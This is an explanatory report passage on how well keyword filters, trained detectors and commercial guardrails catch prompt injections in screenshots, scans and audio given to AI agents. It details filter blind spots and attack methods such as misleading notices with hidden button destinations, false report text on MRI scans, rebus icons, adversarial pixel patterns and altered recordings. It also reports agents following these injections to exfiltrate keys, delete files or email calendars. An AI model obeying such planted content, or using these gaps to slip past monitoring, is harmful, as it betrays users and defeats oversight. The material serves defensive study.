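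The version without the smoothness score is the closest to a pure keyword filter. It caught about half of the attacks and flagged one harmless image in 20. The averages don't show which attacks it missed, but it may have missed all the WebInject and VWA-emb attacks. If it did, and the other six rates stayed the same, the average would have fallen from 66% to just under 50%, almost exactly the measured figure. The smoothness score would then account for the detections on those two types and add little elsewhere, and the text cues alone would catch about 77% of the five mainly written types. Other combinations would also fit the averages.

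Even so, it is good evidence for cue matching. The patterns needed no training or graphics processor. Replacing them with Llama-3-8B, a general-purpose language model, lowered the detection rate by 29 points and doubled the false alarm rate, even though the smoothness score and contrast reversal were still in place. This result applies to a small model from 2024. GPT-4o, which examined the images directly, had a slightly higher detection rate than the version without the smoothness score (55% against 49%) and a lower false alarm rate.

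The rates are a better guide here than the F1 scores reported with them. The Llama-3-8B version has a reported F1 score of 0.56, but at a detection rate of 37% the score can't exceed 0.54, even with no false alarms. The developers may have calculated the scores from pooled images and the rates by averaging over types.

Five detectors designed for typed text did worse than the patterns when the developers ran them on transcripts of the images made with DeepSeek-OCR. PromptGuard, a Meta classifier that looks for injections and jailbreaks, caught 55% of the EIA attacks and none of the other seven types. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove planted instructions, caught 29% on average, but 76% and 78% of the two VPI-Bench types. The other three caught 2% or less on average. One possible reason is that these detectors look for text that reads like an attack on a model, whereas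 the patterns also cover ordinary invitations to click or sign in. That would also help explain why the detectors' average false alarm rates were at most 2%. The comparison isn't exact because the transcripts came from a different OCR program.

The choice of OCR program seems to matter little as long as it copies text competently. Two configurations of Tesseract gave similar F1 scores, and the much slower Qwen3-VL and GPT-4o raised the score only to 0.76. The score fell to 0.46 with LLaVA-1.5, an older model that is better at describing pictures than at transcribing the text in them.

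Matching is also fast. The complete check took 1.81 seconds per image, of which contrast reversal and OCR took 1.788 seconds, the smoothness score 0.021 and pattern matching 0.001. GPT-4o took 14.5 seconds per image. For a task with 20 screenshots, the cue-based detector would add 36 seconds and GPT-4o almost five minutes. A developer who already runs OCR for another purpose can add a list of cues with almost no added delay.

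The developers also added random noise to the screenshots, and the F1 score was still about 0.8 under strong noise. This suggests that the detector can handle compression and poor displays. It is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker, who could choose a busy background to raise the smoothness score or reword the text to avoid the patterns. All eight attacks came from earlier research, so none was designed to get past this detector.

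### A recommendation without a comparison

Advice to filter with regular expressions is more common than evidence that it works. Yeo and Choi write in *Multimodal Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) that such filtering can "significantly strengthen model defenses". They tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, by asking them to summarise web pages and documents with planted text. The text was meant to make the model either reveal its system prompt or write a story containing instructions for making a weapon.

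It is unclear whether a filter was running during these tests. According to the abstract, the models had no protection beyond their own safeguards, but according to the methods section, regular expressions first removed HTML comments and common attack phrases from the text of the page. The planted text hijacked four of the eight models, which is evidence against the filter only if the methods section is right. Yeo and Choi also don't report results with and without filtering, so readers can't calculate how many attacks it stopped.

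The basic wording of the story request contained none of the phrases that the methods section gives as examples for removal, so a filter limited to such phrases would have left it unchanged. Deleting matches is particularly weak in this respect compared with blocking the whole input, because everything that isn't on the list still reaches the model.

The study offers even less evidence about images, which it tested only on GPT-4o and Claude 3. GPT-4o followed the planted instruction, while Claude 3 followed it only in part. The regular expressions applied only to the page's text, so the image test couldn't have measured their effect. Yeo and Choi also reconstructed some of their success rates because the records from their early runs were incomplete.

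### Whether commercial filters read images

Many developers use a ready-made guardrail from their cloud provider. These products usually offer a word filter, an injection check or both. The injection checks are mostly trained classifiers rather than word lists. Three large providers document no plain word filter that reads images, and their injection checks differ in how much they cover images.

| Product | Plain word filter | Injection check on images |
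|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Yes, for text | In four regions, if the developer enables it |
| Google Model Armor | None listed | Image screening since June 2026, initially as a preview |
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | Separate blocklists, for text | None in the documented interface, which accepts only text |

Amazon's word filter matches fixed strings. It accepts up to 10,000 entries of at most three words each, according to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, so a developer can't enter "ignore all previous instructions" in full. AWS suggests using the filter to block profanity, offensive language and competitors' names. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists custom regular expressions under a different filter, for sensitive information such as social security numbers. Of the safeguard descriptions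 on that page, only the one for content filters mentions images.

One of those content filters looks for "prompt attacks", which include jailbreaks and injections. AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters* says this category covers images in Northern Virginia, Oregon, Frankfurt and Tokyo. In eight other regions, image filtering is in preview and excludes prompt attacks. The default is text only, so the developer has to turn on image filtering. The developer also has to tag the parts of the input to be checked. The sample code on the same page enables images for hate, insults, sexual content and violence but leaves prompt attacks on text only, so a developer who copied it unchanged would have no injection check on images.

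Even when fully enabled, the filter checks only the first 100 words of text in an image. That is enough for a street sign, but a screenshot of a news page or an inbox can contain several hundred words. The filter would probably miss an instruction near the bottom, but the agent's model could still read it.

Google added image screening to Model Armor on 25 June 2026 and an option to select it in the console on 1 July, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. The *Model Armor overview* describes the screening as a way to detect threats, sensitive information and policy violations in images and the text within them. It works only in the "us" and "eu" multi-regions, on JPEG, PNG and BMP files of up to 4 MB. It does not cover images inside other files, so an instruction in a picture inside a PDF could go undetected.

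Model Armor also doesn't support prompts that combine text and images, even though a question sent with a picture is the most common use of a multimodal model. The developer has to submit the picture separately, and the standard methods accept only one image per request. If the request goes to a regional endpoint that lacks image screening, the service reports a failure. An application that lets the input through after such a failure would have no image check, even though its developer had configured one.

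Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether Prompt Shields can scan images. *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety* includes a 2024 note saying that Prompt Shields analyses attacks embedded in "documents or images". But the documented developer interface accepts the user's prompt and accompanying documents only as text strings, and it has no field for an image. The interface is better evidence than the release note of what a developer can submit, and *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* also describes Prompt Shields as scanning text. The same page lists a separate image service, which checks for sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm but not for injections. A preview feature for custom categories can search both text and images for harmful content that the developer defines, though the page doesn't mention injections as a use.

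Prompt Shields can still help check images if the developer supplies the OCR. It accepts up to five documents totaling no more than 10,000 characters, so a transcript of a typical screenshot would fit. In its newer Foundry platform, Microsoft checks both user input and tool output for planted instructions. Checking tool output is important for computer-use agents because most of the outside material they process arrives while they are working, not with the user's request.

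Filters cover audio less than images. Google Cloud states that Model Armor supports neither audio nor video, and Microsoft's Foundry guardrails don't apply to prompts and outputs processed by audio models such as Whisper. AWS's image filter doesn't accept images with embedded video. To check a recording with these products, a developer has to transcribe it and submit the text.

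## Which written attacks are caught and which are missed

The short keyword list caught sample (a), which contains a command for the agent to delete files, and missed samples (b) and (c), which contain only false statements. It is plausible that detectors in general catch attacks that contain an explicit instruction and miss attacks that only mislead.

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of attack directly, using the test collection that SnapGuard's developers also used. Instead of keyword lists, it tested general-purpose models prompted to look for attacks and models trained to detect them. These detectors could in principle recognise an attack by its meaning, but in practice they rely on much the same cues as a keyword list.

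### Twelve detectors on the same attacks

The collection contains 991 malicious texts from five kinds of attack and 2,707 harmless texts of the same types, such as forum comments, emails and image captions. Two annotators examined every malicious text, and Liu and colleagues recorded an explicit instruction only if both saw one. This gave 601 texts with an explicit instruction and 390 without.

The 390 come from only two attacks. In VWA-adv, the attacker alters a product photograph so that captioning software misdescribes it, for example by giving a false price. In EIA, the attacker adds a form field that collects personal data, and the text may simply label the field as the place to enter an address. The annotators interpreted "explicit" broadly, counting an email that politely asks for the company's bank account number even though it gives no order and doesn't mention an AI.

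Six of the twelve detectors check text:

- KAD, short for known-answer detection, tells a language model to repeat a secret code and ignore the text under test. If the model fails to repeat the code, it has presumably followed an instruction in the text.
- DataSentinel works the same way, but its developers trained the model against simulated attackers.
- PromptArmor asks GPT-4o whether the text contains a malicious instruction.
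- PromptGuard is Meta's trained classifier.
- Embedding-T turns the text into a vector and applies a simple classifier to it.
- A combined detector raises an alarm if any of the other five does.

The other six check images. They include GPT-4o and the older LLaVA-1.5, each prompted to look for attacks, and a combined detector that works like the one for text.

KAD and Embedding-T caught nothing at all. The table shows the detection rates of the others, in percent.

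| Attack | Texts | PromptArmor | DataSentinel | PromptGuard | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With an explicit instruction** | | | | | |
| EIA, form fields | 62 | 92 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| VPI-Bench, web pages | 114 | 96 | 86 | 0 | 98 |
| VPI-Bench, emails and messages | 31 | 55 | 39 | 0 | 71 |
| WASP, forum posts and issue reports | 84 | 61 | 0 | 0 | 61 |
| VWA-adv, image captions | 94 | 40 | 10 | 13 | 40 |
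| Pop-up, false dialogue windows | 216 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Without one** | | | | | |
| VWA-adv, image captions | 204 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| EIA, form fields | 186 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combined detector caught 288 of the 601 texts with an explicit instruction (48%) and 17 of the 390 without one (4%). Excluding the pop-ups, which behave quite differently from the other texts, raises the rate for explicit instructions to 74%. The hypothesis therefore holds up well for texts without an explicit instruction, which the detector almost always missed, but it has large exceptions among texts with one.

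EIA offers the cleanest comparison because both versions of the attack try to get the agent to type personal data into the attacker's field. The best text detectors caught 92% to 100% of the texts that stated an instruction and none of those that didn't. But the two versions also differ in tone. The published example that states an instruction is in capital letters, starts with a warning and demands that the reader verify their identity, and a detector might react to any of these features.

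The example without an instruction, like the notice in sample (b), could appear word for word on a legitimate website, so even a better text detector would have no basis for flagging it.

Liu and colleagues also rewrote the WASP posts by hand, removing the explicit instructions but keeping the purpose. PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%. The main results give a rate of 61% on the original posts, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, but the fall is large from either figure. This is stronger evidence that wording affects detection than the comparison between attacks, because each rewritten post has the same aim as its original. GPT-4o still recognised about a third of the rewritten posts, so it doesn't rely on explicit wording alone. The paper doesn't report whether agents still obeyed these posts, so some of those that escaped detection may also have stopped working.

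### Open instructions that detectors miss

All 216 pop-up texts contain an explicit instruction, but the five text detectors together caught only three. Liu and colleagues attribute this to additional text that obscures the instruction. The published example is a short heading about viewing an advertisement's details, followed by a polite request to click a numbered element. It reads like an ordinary website prompt, which probably explains the misses at least as much as the additional text does.

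When GPT-4o examined screenshots of the same pop-ups, it caught 75% of them. PromptArmor also uses GPT-4o, and its prompt was the same except that it referred to a text instead of an image, so the difference in detection must come from the input. A screenshot shows a box covering part of the page, while an OCR transcript keeps only the words in the box, which are the least suspicious part of the attack.

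PromptGuard's results don't fit the hypothesis either. It caught every explicit EIA text and none from WASP or VPI-Bench, although all of these state an instruction. Something other than openness must explain the difference, perhaps how closely a text resembles the detector's training examples. Liu and colleagues found signs of this when they retrained Embedding-T on half of the WASP posts. Its detection rate on the remaining posts rose from zero to 90%, but it still caught nothing from any other attack.

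Zhuowen Liu's *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examined this explanation with fifteen text detectors released between 2023 and 2026. One test set, AgentDojo, places attacks in the output of an agent's tools, such as calendar entries and lists of transactions, and every attack tries to make the agent take an action. Another, BIPIA, inserts attacks into emails, tables and programming questions. When set to flag 1% of harmless inputs, the detector PIGuard caught 95% of the BIPIA attacks and 2% of the AgentDojo attacks.

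PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on AgentDojo, caught 82% of the attacks there but only 38% of the BIPIA attacks. Its training data did not overlap with any of the test sets, though its developers had trained it on similar material from agents.

PIGuard often missed attacks even when their wording was in its training data. The data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in a third test set, but as short standalone prompts. When the instructions appeared inside a tool's output, PIGuard detected those 53 in 52% of cases and the other nine in 56%. A keyword list does better in this respect because it matches a listed phrase wherever it occurs, but the wording has to be almost identical.

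What an instruction asks for also affects whether it is caught. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three trained classifiers, ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, on instructions that override the user's request but sound innocent, such as an instruction to translate the answer or write it in code. Biswas set the threshold on a standard collection of typed prompts and applied it unchanged to attacks inside documents.

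| Share of attacks missed (%) | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2, large | Prompt Guard 2, small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent-sounding instructions | 69 | 69 | 97 |
| Scams and misinformation | 65 | 22 | 90 |

The larger Prompt Guard 2 caught a much higher share of planted text that was harmful in itself than of planted text that wasn't. For the other two detectors the difference was small, mainly because they missed most of both kinds.

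Biswas also tested the same instructions in different surroundings. ProtectAI-v2 gave the innocent-sounding instructions an average score of 0.52 out of 1 when they stood alone, but 0.07 inside an ordinary document. The drop wasn't due to length, since the instructions scored 0.60 with 600 characters of meaningless padding around them and 0.007 with the same amount of coherent text. The classifier seems to score the passage as a whole, so ordinary text around an attack can hide it. A keyword match doesn't depend on the surrounding text, but it would need an entry for every innocent-sounding task an attacker might choose.

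Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge, missed 81% of the innocent-sounding instructions, largely because its threshold was too high. It scored a randomly chosen attack of this kind above a randomly chosen harmless document 91% of the time, so a lower threshold could have caught many more of these attacks.

### Attacks that pass for ordinary work

An injected instruction can be plainly visible and still look like something the agent should do. VPI-Bench, by Cao and colleagues, measures how often this works, using 306 test cases on replicas of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. The attacks appear in pop-ups on the first three sites, and as messages or emails on the other two. About 72% of the cases require access to the computer itself, for example to find a file containing bank details and use it to fill in a form.

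A 2025 study tested two computer-use agents, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 3.5, and six browser-use agents, built on GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. All of these models are now old. Three language models judged by majority vote whether the agent had completed the attacker's task, and their verdict matched that of human judges in 95% of the cases checked. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

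| Where the attack appeared | Computer use, Sonnet 3.7 | Computer use, Sonnet 3.5 | Browser use, range of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 32 | 4 | 74–100 |
| Booking.com | 37 | 12 | 75–98 |
| BBC News | 17 | 0 | 49–96 |
| Messenger | 46 | 51 | 17–77 |
| Email | 37 | 45 | 30–50 |

As a computer-use agent, Sonnet 3.5 resisted nearly all the pop-ups but carried out about half of the tasks that arrived as messages or emails. It recognized the attack in about two thirds of cases on Booking.com and BBC News, but on email both computer-use agents did so in fewer than 16% of cases. People often ask each other for files by email, whereas a pop-up asking for a file is out of place on a news site. The browser-use agents showed the opposite pattern, with pop-ups succeeding more often than messages, though email attacks still worked on them at least 30% of the time. These agents also lacked the protections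 in Anthropic's computer-use framework and faced different test cases, so the results don't allow a fair comparison between the two types of agent.

Whether an agent attempts an injected task can depend on what the user asked it to do. Cao and colleagues asked an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro either to reply to the emails in an inbox or to summarise them. It attempted the injected task in 96.67% of cases when replying and 16.67% when summarising. Replying already involves writing and sending messages, so a planted request to send something fits in. A keyword filter that reads only the email would return the same result in both cases, despite the almost sixfold difference in the attempt rate.

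Text detectors also miss more of these attacks in messages than on web pages. In WAInjectBench, the combined detector caught 98% of the VPI-Bench attacks on web pages but 71% of those in emails and messages, though the second figure is imprecise because it is based on only 31 attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes a detector with a similar weakness. In a sample of its errors in predicting which attacks would fully succeed, 44% were missed attacks, especially meeting confirmations that resembled normal scheduling.

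OpenAI describes a 2025 email attack that outside researchers reported to it. The email follows up on a supposed meeting about a company restructuring and lists tasks for the recipient. The tasks include looking up an employee's name and address and submitting them to an outside system, which the email presents as a routine compliance check. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. According to OpenAI, filters placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch attacks this developed, because doing so means recognising a lie, often without the facts needed to check it.

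The OpenAI email contains explicit instructions, so open and misleading attacks overlap in practice. An attacker can state an order plainly and lie only about who is entitled to give it.

Some written attacks work without any command words. *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation* (2026) tested whether text posing as information about a document, such as its source, its status or the rules for quoting it, could make a model disclose material that it should have withheld. Ordinary injections contained an average of 3.25 command cues, such as "ignore" or "reveal", and raised the rate of disclosure by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model. The disguised texts contained no command cues but still raised the rate by 20.5 points on DeepSeek V4 Pro and 29.8 points on DeepSeek V4 Flash. A filter that looks only for command words would have missed them. It could also look for the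 document-information cues that the disguised texts did contain, an average of 5.67 each, but it might then block genuine documents that describe their sources and permissions.

### Harmless notices with hidden destinations

Sample (b), the false notice about an expired session, has a close counterpart in AdaptiveVPI, a test collection from November 2026. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) wrote six short notices like those websites display every day. Two ask visitors to confirm that they are human, two ask them to sign in, and two ask for permission to send notifications or install a browser extension. Each has a single button, whose destination is specified in the page's code and isn't shown on the screen.

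The button leads to a file download, a fake sign-in form or a page that asks for authorisation. Zhang and colleagues combined the six notices and three destinations with screenshots of ten real websites, which gave 180 pages for browser-use agents and another 180 for computer-use agents. They ran each page three times. An attack counted as successful if the agent requested the file, typed something on the sign-in page or granted the authorisation before any alarm. The collection also covers attackers who rewrite a notice after each failed attempt, but the results below are for fixed wording.

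Both agents used the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 89.3% of runs on the browser-use agent and 92.0% on the computer-use agent. Zhang and colleagues also ran the openly worded pop-ups from VPI-Bench against the same model and defences. The table shows the success rates in percent.

| Defence | Open pop-ups, browser use | Open pop-ups, computer use | Harmless-looking notices, browser use | Harmless-looking notices, computer use |
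|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 82.7 | 89.3 | 92.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with a detection prompt | 35.1 | 82.7 | 89.3 | 92.0 |
| WARD-2B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 87.0 | 91.5 |
| SnapGuard | 0.0 | 17.3 | 15.9 | 24.3 |

WARD-2B is a small vision-language model trained to classify web pages as malicious or harmless. It stopped every openly worded pop-up but almost none of the harmless-looking notices. DeAction, which checks the agent's proposed actions instead of the page, also stopped all the openly worded pop-ups on the browser-use agent.

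The 35.1% for undefended browser-use agents understates how persuasive the open pop-ups were. The agent attempted the injected task in 98.8% of runs but often failed to finish tasks with several steps, such as uploading a file and then deleting the original. WARD-2B, SnapGuard and DeAction each reduced the attempts to zero. For the computer-use agent, the open pop-up figures come from only 52 pages with a download button, so the comparison with the other notices is less exact.

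WARD-2B's results fit the hypothesis well, but its training may explain part of them. Several of the researchers who built VPI-Bench also developed WARD, so the training may have prepared it for that style of pop-up in particular. The harmless-looking notices are less overt than the VPI-Bench pop-ups and also new to the detector, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

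Three detectors from WAInjectBench never raised an alarm on the harmless-looking notices: Embedding-T, its counterpart for images, and LLaVA-1.5 with a detection prompt. This adds little further support because the three detectors are weak in general. They didn't stop any of the open pop-ups either, and in WAInjectBench they had caught between 0% and 3% of all attacks.

SnapGuard is the closest of these defences to a keyword filter, but nearly all the alarms behind its apparent success came from its check on image smoothness rather than its word patterns. On the browser-use agent, uniform borders in the screenshots pushed most pages below the smoothness threshold, regardless of the wording of their notices. None of the six notices contains the word "click" or an instruction to ignore the user's request. If SnapGuard had used only its text cues, the attacks would probably have succeeded almost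 as often as with no defence.

The alarms could also come too late. On the computer-use agent, SnapGuard often let the notice pass and raised an alarm only at the sparse sign-in or authorisation page that followed. This stopped all attacks that needed a second step, but about 73% of the download attacks, which need only one click, still succeeded.

### False statements that need no command

Sample (c), the scan with a false finding written on it, is the clearest case of an attack that only misleads. In *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) tested a similar attack on ten models, none approved for clinical use. The models had to decide whether brain scans from 600 MRI studies showed a tumour. On clean images, the median model correctly identified 59% of the healthy scans as tumour-free. When the text of a false radiology report was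 visible in the image, all ten models reported a tumour in every healthy scan. The median attack success rate was 97%.

In another condition, the text was too faint for people to notice, but the models could still read it. The median attack success rate was 57%, and the median model wrongly reported a tumour in 84% of healthy scans. Warnings in the prompt reduced these figures to 44% and 67%, but three models still reported a tumour in every healthy scan.

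A word list can't distinguish such a report from a true one, but a rule about where text may appear could help. A hospital whose scanners print only a name, a date and a few measurements could hold back any image containing a full sentence, whatever the sentence says. This works only where the legitimate text is short and predictable. Akbasli and colleagues recommend controls on where images come from and mandatory checks by a person.

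### Whether the missed attacks are the dangerous ones

Biswas also checked whether models would have ignored the missed attacks anyway. Two small models obeyed 41% and 43% of the attacks in documents. The attacks that ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed succeeded about as often (38% to 44%) as the attacks they caught (37% to 46%). These two detectors let through 53% to 68% of the attacks that worked.

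Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, found that detectors based on a model's internal state as it processes a text differ in which attacks they catch. PIShield, which is trained to distinguish clean inputs from those containing an injection, was worse at detecting successful attacks than failed ones. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it ranked failed attacks above harmless texts 90% of the time but successful attacks only 64% of the time. On Gemma 4, the figures were 98% and 82%. Attention Tracker measures whether the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction. On Qwen, it was better at detecting successful attacks, ranking them above harmless texts 95% of the time, compared with 69% for failed attacks.

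Gupta and Tembey work for a security company, and their methods need access to a model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have. Still, their results suggest that a detector trained on the signs of an attack may do best on attacks the model would have resisted. Neither study tested a keyword list, which looks for an even narrower set of signs, so we don't know whether it would also do best on those attacks.

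### Features of caught and missed attacks

Openness is therefore one of several features that affect detection, and an attack can be open in one way and inconspicuous in another. The table lists the features with the clearest measurements. Most of the figures come from trained or prompted detectors, because hardly anyone has tested plain keyword lists on these attacks.

| Feature | More often caught | More often missed | Measured difference |
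|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the text | States an instruction | Makes a false statement or labels a form field | EIA, best text detectors: 92–100% caught against 0% (Liu and colleagues) |
| Subject | Scams and misinformation | Innocent-sounding tasks, such as translation | Larger Prompt Guard 2: 78% caught against 31% (Biswas) |
| Surroundings | Instruction stands alone | Instruction sits in an ordinary document | ProtectAI-v2: average score of 0.52 against 0.07 (Biswas) |
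| Familiarity | Input resembles the detector's training data | Input has an unfamiliar form | PIGuard: 95% caught against 2% (Zhuowen Liu) |
| Channel | Text on a web page | Email or chat message | VPI-Bench, combined text detector: 98% caught against 71% (Liu and colleagues) |
| What the detector receives | Screenshot of a pop-up | Only the words in the pop-up | GPT-4o: 75% caught against 1% (Liu and colleagues) |
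| Where the harm is visible | In the wording | Only in the destination of a button | WARD-2B, browser use: 0% of attacks succeeded against 87% (Zhang and colleagues) |

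## Attacks that contain no words to match

The harmless-looking sign-in notices still consisted of words, which OCR could pass to a filter. Other attacks leave a keyword filter nothing to match, because they convey the instruction through drawings, slight changes to an image's pixels, or changes to a sound.

### How a picture becomes vectors

A language model doesn't process letters directly. It splits typed text into tokens and looks up a vector for each one. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI*, a 2025 post by the chip company's red team (staff who attack AI systems to find weaknesses), describes how models such as Llama 4 add a picture:

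1. The system resizes the picture, and a vision encoder, a network that specialises in images, processes it in small patches.
2. The system converts each patch into a vector of the same length as the vectors for text tokens.
3. It inserts the patch vectors into the sequence of text vectors.
4. The model processes the whole sequence together.

Training tends to give related content similar vectors. In NVIDIA's example, the vector for an image patch that shows "STOP" on a road sign ends up close to the vector for the typed word. An attacker can similarly use a drawing to convey an idea that would otherwise require a word.

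A filter could try to translate the patch vectors back into words. *EmbedLens*, a tool described in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), compares a patch vector h with the vector e of every token in the vocabulary and lists the closest:

similarity = (h · e) / (‖h‖ ‖e‖)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. But the closest words are often uninformative. *LatentLens* (2026) mentions that 40% to 60% of patch vectors were interpretable this way as they entered one model. *Revisit What You See* (2025) used a related method on vectors from a model's last layer for 500 photographs. The top-ranked word named an object in the photograph for only 2% of the vectors, and at least one of the top 30 words did so for 22%. These figures are low partly because many patches show only background. Still, a keyword filter would receive jumbled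 words with many gaps and no grammar.

### Picture puzzles

NVIDIA's team showed a model a rebus, a puzzle in which pictures stand for words. The pictures were a printer, a person waving and a globe, and the model wrote a program that prints "Hello, world". In other videos, icons stood for system-level commands, and the model read a file in one case and deleted a file in another.

These are demonstrations without success rates. The post also doesn't name the model in the videos or give the user's request. If the user asked the model to solve the puzzle, the videos don't show a prompt injection. That would require the model to follow the icons while working on something else, such as summarising the page on which they appear.

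The attacker needs only a place to put the picture, not access to the model, but the attack fails if the model can't solve the puzzle. *Hidden Meanings in Plain Sight* (2026) tested open models on rebus puzzles, and none gave the exact answer more than 10% of the time. Increasing the size of InternVL 3.5 from 4 to 30 billion parameters raised its score only from 4.7% to 5.2%. However, those puzzles stood for idioms, which are harder to work out than an icon for deleting a file, and today's best models are far more capable than the ones tested. NVIDIA notes that training models to solve visual puzzles makes these attacks more practical.

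A developer could have another model describe each image, then run the keyword filter on the description. But a description that mentions a bin and a document would fit almost any screenshot of a computer desktop.

An attacker can also split a request between text and image so that each part looks harmless. *Cross-Modal Obfuscation for Jailbreak Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports jailbreaks of this kind that an OCR keyword filter never caught.

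### Pixel patterns that trigger commands

An attacker who has a copy of the model can use software to calculate how each pixel affects the probability that the model will output a chosen command. The software adjusts the pixels slightly to raise that probability, then repeats both steps many times. The resulting pattern doesn't spell anything, so OCR has no command to extract.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, measured how often such patterns lead a computer-use agent to cause real changes. They put the altered image on two web pages under their own control, a software project page and a copy of a technical blog, and gave the agent a harmless task. The 15 malicious goals fell into three groups:

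- Confidentiality: copying private material, such as a login key, to a folder chosen by the attacker.
- Integrity: changing settings, scripts or records.
- Availability: deleting or moving files, or stopping a service.

With two pages and four user tasks, this gave 120 cases for each of five models, or 600 in total. The table shows the percentage of cases that reached each stage.

| Model | Model produced the command | Agent software accepted it as an action | Command had the intended effect |
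|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8 | 43.3 | 14.2 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2 | 50.0 | 6.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| All | 84.5 | 47.0 | 20.3 |

No stage strengthened the attacks. Most of those that failed did so because the agent was clumsy. Aguvis often produced malformed commands, EvoCUA kept inspecting the page without acting, and UI-TARS clicked in the wrong places. Some agents typed the command into the wrong window. None of these obstacles was a security check, so a more competent agent might carry out more of the attacks. (The attack did work less often on the larger of the two Qwen models, though.)

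The first column may overstate how often the models produced the command in live use, because Liu and colleagues describe some of these successes as coming from tests on saved screenshots. On a live page, rendering, cropping and compression can disturb the pattern. All four user tasks also required the agent to open a terminal, the window for typing commands. The attack might do worse during a task that doesn't require one, such as booking a hotel.

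In some successful runs, the agent carried out the malicious command and then returned to the user's task, so a user who looked only at the result might notice nothing. However, the command became text when the model produced it, so a check on the agent's commands could examine it at that point.

To build each pattern, Liu and colleagues needed the weights of the model they meant to hijack, which are the numerical values it learned in training. The pattern also had to appear at an exact position on the screen. In a separate test, it produced the command in 11 of 12 attempts at the original position and in none of 96 attempts at eight other positions. A different window size or a banner at the top of the page might therefore stop the attack by moving the pattern.

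If a model's weights aren't public, an attacker can build the image on another model and hope that it transfers. *MIRAGE* (2026), which presents a hard-to-notice attack on web agents, describes a trade-off between hiding the changes from people and making them work on other models. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested hidden changes on GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 without access to their weights, but the changes were meant to alter image captions and answers to questions, not to run commands. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) also covers transfer to leading models, but cautions that its success rates may not apply to every model or application.

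Changing a caption is easier than triggering an action, because a tool call has to contain the exact function name and details in a format the software accepts. *Repeat-After-Me* gives this as a reason why earlier image attacks seldom caused serious harm on leading commercial models. The clearest danger is therefore to agents built on open models, whose weights anyone can download.

Pixel changes may also help attacks that do contain words. After testing small and blurred lettering, Balakrishnan and colleagues slightly altered such images so that a model would interpret them as closer to the original text. An attacker might use this to get a model to follow commands in lettering that OCR can't read.

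### Altered recordings

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to sound. The attacker alters a recording that a user will later give to an AI assistant, such as a meeting, a song or the soundtrack of a video. The changes add no spoken command, but they cause the model to begin its reply with a sentence the attacker chose, such as one announcing that it will download a certain file. The model then follows its own sentence as an instruction.

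An accurate transcript of the recording would contain only the original speech, so a keyword filter should find nothing, although Chen and colleagues did not test this. Comparing speakers' voices presumably wouldn't help either, since there is no second speaker.

The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask about the recording, so Chen and colleagues optimised each recording against 100 sample requests and pushed the model to give more attention to the recording than to the request. They made the changes sound like the echo of a room, which is less noticeable than the electronic noise that simpler methods add.

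In tests on 13 open models with 100 new requests, the recordings had an average success rate of between 79% and 96%, depending on what the attacker wanted the model to do. The aims included making the model claim that it heard nothing, spread false information or misuse tools. SpeechGPT was the exception, with rates of 15% to 42%. This may be because it represents sound with only 1,000 different tokens, which leaves the attacker less room for fine adjustments.

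Three of the models could use tools. On Ultravox-v5 and Phi-4-Multimodal, the attacks made the model search the web, download a file or email the user's calendar entries to the attacker 78% to 100% of the time. On Voxtral-Mini, the calendar attack succeeded only 59% of the time, because the model often requested the user's confirmation before sending the email.

The attack works less often in longer recordings. When Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds of audio, the attack on the small model Gemma-3n worked 97% of the time in a one-minute clip but 58% of the time in a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the rate to 89%.

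To build these recordings, the attacker needs the weights of the target model or a closely related one. Chen and colleagues used the open versions of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini to attack voice agents that Microsoft and Mistral offer commercially. Tool misuse succeeded 58% of the time on Microsoft's agent, 65% on Mistral's smaller agent, and 41% on Mistral's larger one, which has the same audio encoder as Voxtral-Mini but a different language model. These rates are somewhat inflated because the team used only recordings that had already worked on the open models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that attacks still transfer poorly between unrelated model families.

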